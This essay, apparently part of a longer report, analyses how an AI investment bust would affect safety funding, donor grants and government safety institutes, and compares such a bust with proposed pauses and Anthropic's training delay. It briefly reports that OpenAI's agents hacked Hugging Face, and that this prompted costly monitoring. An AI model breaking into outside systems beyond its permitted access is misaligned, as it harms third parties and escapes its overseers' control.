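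Developers rarely say how much they spend on safety. The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026, reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some researchers want a far larger share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that developers spend at least one-third of their AI R&D money on safety and ethical use.

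Anthropic used roughly $6.5 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 for purposes other than serving paying customers. Six percent of that is $390 million, or almost $800 million a year. This is a loose estimate, since one week may not be typical and some of the $6.5 billion wasn't research, and it leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure effort.

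Anthropic has enough cash to fund safety work for years. Its founders also hold a special share, which Mowshowitz expects will keep them largely in control indefinitely, so outside shareholders would struggle to force cuts if the share price fell. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down in its filing how willing it is to make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it still depends on new investment.

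Some safety spending goes to running costs rather than research. OpenAI started monitoring its riskiest work more closely after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If that work cost $1 billion, monitoring would add about $200 million. Switching it off would cut the total bill by a sixth without ending any experiments, which would tempt a company that was short of money.

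### Research that donors pay for

The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026, even though chip shares had been falling since June. Its grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

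Most of this money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving expected around $1 billion of its AI grants in 2026 to come from Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The foundation belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune from shares in Meta, which he co-founded as Facebook. Other donors gave a little over $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, across all its causes (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

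Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, along with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All three gave money to AI safety, so much of the field's funding has depended on a few volatile assets.

Two of those assets, Meta's shares and FTX, collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes that year. Its staff resigned within days of FTX's collapse, and some grantees never got their money. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it reconsidered its standards.

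A similar fall today would start from a much higher level. Suppose a hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away a tenth of its assets each year. If AI shares lost half their value, its assets would fall to $7 billion and its yearly gifts from $1 billion to $700 million. That would be a substantial cut, but $700 million is still twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

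The immediate effect might be smaller still. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, not money, so it could probably lose some funding before it made fewer grants. Grants that run for two or three years would also keep some organizations funded through a short bust. Grantees spend much of their money on renting compute and competing for researchers, so each dollar might buy more if compute prices and salaries fell.

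Some donors hold AI shares as a hedge. They reason that if AI advances quickly, they will have more to give when safety work is most urgent, and if it stalls, they will lose money when the work can wait. This works when shares fall because the technology has disappointed people, but if higher interest rates or bad loans cause the fall, donors lose money while models keep improving. Critics object that owning AI shares gives donors a financial reason not to support strict limits on AI.

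### What Anthropic's share price does to pledged gifts

Anthropic's stock market listing could multiply the money available to charities. The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its employees take part in a program in which Anthropic adds one to three shares for each share they pledge to donate. TechCrunch valued the fund, the pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion when the stock traded at about $95, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

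Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares. That pledge was worth almost $80 billion at the last private valuation (Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offering price of $83.

All the gifts are in shares, so a discounted offering would have reduced their value in proportion. The table applies TechCrunch's method and the founders' figures to several prices.

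| Share price | Fund, employee pledges and matches | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $95 (early on the first day) | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| $87.64 (November 23) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| About $59 (last private valuation) | $97 billion | $80 billion |
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | $68 billion | $56 billion |

A failed offering would have caused a different problem, because charities can't pay salaries with shares that are hard to sell. The pledges would have kept some value on paper, but the money might have arrived years later. Founders could also withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's filing describes as voluntary and revocable.

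The offering succeeded, but a bust could still reduce the gifts before anyone sells the shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall. Employees can also donate shares to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

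Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if AI safety received 1% of the $144 billion, that $1.44 billion would be more than Coefficient Giving seems likely to commit to the field in 2026. A fall in Anthropic's shares would therefore matter most to organizations that had already grown expecting this money.

### Government institutes

Government safety institutes have much smaller budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had an annual budget of about £66 million (almost $90 million) in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than three times these two budgets combined.

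A bust would affect the budgets of government AI safety institutes mainly through politics. Britain plans its departments' spending several years ahead, and its institute's £66 million is too small to matter much in a budget crisis. But ministers might see the institute as an easy cut if they decided AI had been overhyped. In June 2025, during the boom, the US Commerce Department removed "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a greater role in helping American companies compete.

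### What technology companies cut in 2022 and 2023

The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 give some evidence of how managers treat safety staff when they want to save money. Most of these safety staff worked on harmful content, misinformation or the fairness of algorithms, rather than on the dangers of advanced AI. The table compares the safety staff cuts that regulators, reporters and the companies disclosed with the cuts to all staff.

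| Company | Cut to all staff | Cuts to trust, safety and ethics staff |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About 80% by April 2023 | 30% of trust and safety staff and contractors, including 80% of the engineers; closed its AI ethics team |
| Meta | 22% during 2023 | More than 100 trust and integrity jobs and about 200 contract moderators; closed a responsible innovation team of about two dozen |
| Microsoft | Just under 5% | Closed an AI ethics team that had about 30 members in 2020 and seven by late 2022 |
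| Google | 6% | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit that studies online threats such as extremism |

The figures for Twitter come mostly from Australia's online safety regulator, which compared the company's staffing before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with its staffing in May 2023. In the first round of layoffs, Twitter dismissed about half its employees but only 15% of its trust and safety department, according to Yoel Roth, who ran the department. The later cuts were deepest among the engineers who built its safety tools, whose number dropped from 279 to 55.

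At three of the four companies, small teams that advised on ethics or studied future problems lost a larger share of their staff than the company as a whole. At Twitter, the shares were about equal. Large groups that handled daily problems lost a smaller share than these small teams. Meta said that around 40,000 people, including contractors, worked on safety and security, so the cuts in the table affected less than 1% of them. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, two months after it closed the ethics team, though only 129 of them did so full time.

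This evidence probably makes the cuts look worse than they were, because reporters write more about teams that are cut than teams that survive. Twitter is also unusual, since Musk disagreed with much of its content moderation and might have cut it even if the company had been rich. Still, the pattern suggests that alignment researchers working on future models would be less protected from cuts than people who stop today's models from helping criminals.

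### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Safety research can lose out even when money is plentiful. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company never came close to giving its safety team the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and its requests for more were routinely rejected. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation found the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

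OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considers whether that could help. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they would put more effort into testing models under development. Such testing is closer to the daily safety work that companies tended to protect in 2023.

The promise was vague as well as unfulfilled. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it while safety's share of total compute shrank. If that total grew 2.8-fold a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2.6% of the total by July 2025, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

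This happened during a boom, when OpenAI's leaders had other uses for every chip. A bust that left chips idle could make it easier to give some to safety researchers, while a credit squeeze during which customer demand stayed high would increase competition for chips. The team also lost influence after one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman in November 2023, though one source said its trouble getting compute had started earlier. In either kind of bust, a safety team would need someone senior enough to defend its budget.

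### Why some safety work would survive

Companies have a reason to keep safety staff because driving customers away can be expensive. In July 2023, after Twitter's layoffs, Musk said its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The cuts to moderation were only one cause; some advertisers also objected to Musk's own posts. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has even more reason than an advertiser to care whether the agent follows instructions.

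Insurers could add to the pressure to keep up safety work. In 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. The same year, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began insuring AI agents that passed its safety audits. A developer whose customers need such insurance can't easily cut the safety work that auditors check.

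The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, more than twice the estimated annual cost of its safety compute. A first offense is unlikely to draw the largest fine, but dropping legally required tests would still be a poor way to save money.

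Failures can also interrupt research. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its security and put its largest planned training run on hold. A developer with only a few months of funding might not survive a long interruption, so it would have a reason to keep the safeguards that prevent one.

Some safety research makes models more useful. Researchers interested in AI safety helped develop training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than 100 times as many parameters. A company short of compute would have good reason to keep doing this kind of research.

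These reasons mostly protect safety work with benefits that customers, insurers or regulators can soon see. They do little to protect research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, which is more likely to depend on outside donors or the beliefs of a company's leaders.

### Why the ratio and the amount can disagree

Suppose a developer spends 95 units a year on capabilities and 5 on safety. In a bust, it could cut both by 30%, or cut capabilities by 20% and safety by 60%. Suppose also that a dangerous level of capability is two years away at the original pace, and that capability research slows in proportion to its budget.

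| | No cut | Equal cut of 30% | Capabilities −20%, safety −60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability spending per year | 95 | 66.5 | 76 |
| Safety spending per year | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Safety's share of the total | 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Safety work done in two years | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Years until the dangerous level | 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Safety work done by then | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The ratio matters most for how much safety work the developer will have finished when it reaches the dangerous level. An equal cut would delay that point by almost a year without reducing the safety work done by then. The uneven cut would delay it by six months but halve the safety work done.

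The amount of safety spending matters more when the danger depends on time passing rather than on the developer's own progress. If a rival that hasn't cut its budget will reach the dangerous level in two years, the developer will have only 7 units of safety work to share by then after an equal cut, and 4 after the uneven one. Models already in use can also cause harm every month, however slowly the next one arrives. The amount also matters because some projects have a minimum size. If a program to test models for deception costs 3 units a year, the developer can still afford it after the equal cut but not after the uneven one.

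Even the result for the equal cut depends on how much a spending cut slows research. In Gan's main example, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so a 30% cut slows it by only 16%. If capability spending works the same way here, the developer reaches the dangerous level after 2.4 years with 8.4 units of safety work done, 16% less than without a bust.

But Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. That could be roughly true if safety researchers mainly study the newest models, because smaller models take less compute to study. The equal cut would then leave the developer with about 20% more safety knowledge at the dangerous level than without a bust, and the uneven cut would still leave it with about 43% less. An equal cut could therefore raise or lower the risk, while the uneven cut leaves less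 safety work done under all these assumptions.

A bust could also free compute for safety. In Gan's example, a developer starts with half of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, the same illustrative figure as in Gan's model of racing developers, and falls to 51% if the developer moves some compute from customers to safety, especially early on. The developer would lose much less revenue by doing this in a bust that began with customers leaving. But it could instead give the idle chips to capability researchers, which would speed up development of the models it was trying to make safe.

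Outsiders would need figures from the developers to know which kind of cut had happened. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let independent evaluators monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. Evaluators would need to check amounts as well as percentages, because a developer could cut its safety compute by 30% without changing the percentage it published if its total compute also fell by 30%.

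## Whether a bust would work like a pause

By the estimates above, a deep bust could delay frontier AI by months. Many people want such a delay and have proposed ways to bring it about. A bust would differ from their proposals in who slows down, what they do with the time, and when they start again.

### What people who want a pause ask for

The best-known proposal is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs would spend that time writing shared safety rules with outside experts, and governments would impose the pause if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused.

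Several later proposals would slow AI down without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. It calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

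The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says developers should halt AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes Plan A, the group's longer-term proposal. Under it, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers throughout the pause.

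Some proposals have no fixed end. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, have proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes, however, that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

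The table compares a bust with two of these proposals and with a delay that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026.

| | Open letter, 2023 | Anthropic's delay | Plan A | A bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI labs | One developer | The United States and China | Companies that can't raise money |
| What stops | Training beyond GPT-4's level | The start of one training run | Frontier development | New chips and buildings first, then experiments |
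| Safety work | Labs write shared rules | Anthropic improves security and alignment | Continues | Competes for a smaller budget |
| How long | At least six months | At least six weeks | Five years | Nobody knows in advance |
| Who ends it | Labs or governments | Anthropic | The two governments | Investors and customers |

A bust would most slow the developers with the weakest finances, whether or not their models were the most dangerous. OpenAI might have to cut back while Alphabet carried on. If only American developers slowed down, foreign rivals could catch up. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. It takes that long because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader's discoveries, and has less to copy as the gap closes.

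One advantage of a bust over a voluntary pause is that companies don't have to trust each other. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show they had slowed down. In a bust, a company that can't pay for more chips has to slow down no matter what its rivals do. But this constrains only companies that are short of money, and a rich competitor would have no reason to wait for them.

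The end of a bust may matter even more than the beginning, because it would come when investors expected AI to make money again, even if safety research had made no progress. An impressive new model might bring them back. By contrast, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists resumed the work under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year.

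### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

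In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities is only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous AI by only two to three days, about 6% of that time, because Anthropic's other work continues. Its researchers can still run experiments, train existing models further and use those models to develop new methods. They may have more chips for this, because the delayed run isn't using them. When pretraining starts in January, it will also benefit from whatever they have learned.

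Progress may not depend on the delayed model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered if Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next phase, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out.

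Measures that affect more of a company's research have larger effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study waiting periods, including the 14-day one that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute, down from 64% in its example company.

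| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
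| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year | A rapid acceleration driven by AI research | Larsen and Dean |

A 14-day wait slows AI development more than a single six-week delay because it applies to each new model. A compute cap slows it even more because it cuts the compute for experiments as well as training.

A bust would resemble the cap more than Anthropic's delay, since it would reduce the supply of compute for all kinds of research. By the earlier estimate, halving chip purchases for a year would eventually delay frontier AI by about nine months, roughly a hundred times as long as Anthropic's delay. That comparison is very rough because the nine-month figure comes from a model in which AI doesn't speed up its own development.

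### Whether AI would catch up after a bust

A common objection to pausing AI is that progress might jump suddenly afterward. Researchers call the stored-up potential for such a jump a compute overhang. While developers put off large training runs, chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the first large run after the pause can use both. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of capability. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a slowdown leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely get back to where they would have been without it.

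In an extreme case, nobody would start a larger training run for two years. Without that interruption, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year, the rate assumed earlier, or 196-fold over the two years. The yearly growth is the product of a factor of 3.5 from better algorithms, 1.3 from better chips, and 3.1 from growing budgets.

In the middle column of the table, chips and algorithms improve at those rates during the two years. In the last column, a bust also slows chipmakers and researchers, so compute per dollar improves by only 15% a year and algorithms take two years, rather than one, to improve 3.5-fold.

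| After two years | Usual improvement | Bust slows improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.69 times as high | 1.32 times as high |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 12.25 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| Effective compute of the first new run, at the old budget | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Distance behind the old trend after that run | 10 months | 17 months |
| Budget needed to rejoin the trend at once | 9.5 times the old one | 42 times the old one |

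If improvement continues at the usual pace, the first run after the interruption is a bigger step than a normal year's 14-fold growth, even on the same budget. If investors immediately paid for a run 9.5 times as expensive, a single model would make two years of progress. In the bust column, the first run is a smaller step than in a normal year, and hardly any investor would pay 42 times the old budget to make up the difference.

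Both columns probably exaggerate the jump. A bust wouldn't forbid training, so developers would keep building models with the chips they had and use better methods as they found them. That would leave less progress to release when funding returned. Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang from rules such as a limit on how well new models may predict text, because developers could keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use.

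In Gan's model, the time from automated engineering to superhuman science depends heavily on the supply of chips. At full speed it takes 18 months, with compute doubling every six months. The next table shows results calculated from the model's equations when only the first 12 months change.

| First 12 months | Total time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18 months | None |
| Capability research stops, compute keeps growing | 23 months | 5 months |
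| Compute stops growing, research continues | 25 months | 7 months |
| Both stop | 30 months | 12 months |

A year-long pause loses more than half its effect here because developers restart with four times as much compute. In another paper, Gan finds that permanently halving the share of compute spent on capability research would delay AI by only about four months, for the same reason. A year without new compute causes a longer delay than a year without capability research, even though researchers keep working while compute is flat. This result depends heavily on the assumption that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than the world's stock of chips has been growing.

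There is little historical evidence that technologies make large jumps after an interruption. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Militaries kept developing jet engines, and when drivers began using them in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend.

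The same article suggests reasons why overhangs are rare. A ban makes investors and students lose interest, and some never come back. It also reduces demand for the components the banned technology uses. Racing cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main uses of Nvidia's chips and the only use of TPUs. These arguments apply even more directly to a bust, which begins with lost investment or lost customers. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) opposes a pause for a similar reason, arguing that it would probably turn into a long AI winter because investors' enthusiasm is hard to restart.

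Investment can return quickly, though, as Google's did in 2010. A jump in AI progress is therefore most likely after a credit squeeze that ends before chipmakers cancel new factories and researchers find other work. But the jump would also be smaller, because a short squeeze delays less progress.

### What the extra time would be worth

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. How much good the time does depends on how people use it.

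In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later level of AI capability by 64%. Suppose a bust delayed the whole period from automated engineering to superhuman science by a year, and development then ran as before. The next table again starts from an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Pace of safety research during the extra year | Chance of catastrophe afterward |
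|---|---|
| Usual pace | 39% |
| Half the usual pace | 56% |
| None | 75% |

Gan chose the model's rate of safety learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgment of how much a strict safety regime would help, so the table isn't evidence that safety research is this effective. It does show why cutting safety budgets could waste much of a delay. The same applies to security and government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

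The table also leaves out harm from models that people are already using. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, from the danger of a model in use, which adds up every month. A pause in training removes only the first danger. If an existing model can help criminals break into computers, delaying its successor by a year gives them another year to use it, although defenders also get another year to repair their software. If all the danger came from models in use and safety research achieved nothing, slower progress would increase the total risk, because the world would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability.

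A bust could also come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause long before the most dangerous period may not add any time during that period. Nobody can schedule a bust for when safety researchers could best use the time, such as when they first have models that show the problems they need to solve.

People who want to slow AI also disagree about how much time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A nine-month delay would provide most of the extra year at the low end of Amodei's range, but would make little difference if Lifland is right.

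### Whether developers would test less

A developer short of money might release models sooner and test them less, as in the earlier example of a nearly bankrupt company. There is no real case to study, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of pressure and from other industries.

Competition seems able to shorten testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. Investors were eager to fund AI companies at the time, so a shortage of money probably wasn't the main reason for the shorter testing. Amodei, who runs one of OpenAI's closest competitors, says a commercial "race to the bottom" is very real.

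Studies of older industries suggest that financial strain can make companies less safe. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones, especially smaller carriers, tended to have more accidents. In a 2016 study of American companies, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workers' injury rates rose when companies had more debt or their cash flow fell. Airlines and factories had safety regulators throughout, so AI developers might cut safety work more where the law doesn't require testing. On the other hand, an airline can't undo a crash, while an AI developer can sometimes fix a model within hours of finding a problem.

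Companies that lose money don't always put speed first. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), but that pause followed an embarrassing public failure. Anthropic chose to delay training without an incident (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), but it had completed its record share offering only 11 days before the announcement. At its recent rate, OpenAI would lose about $5 billion in six weeks.

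In a bust, a developer could delay training its next model and still rush to release the one it had just finished. Putting off a large training run can sometimes save a company cash, but putting off the release of a finished model usually costs it sales.
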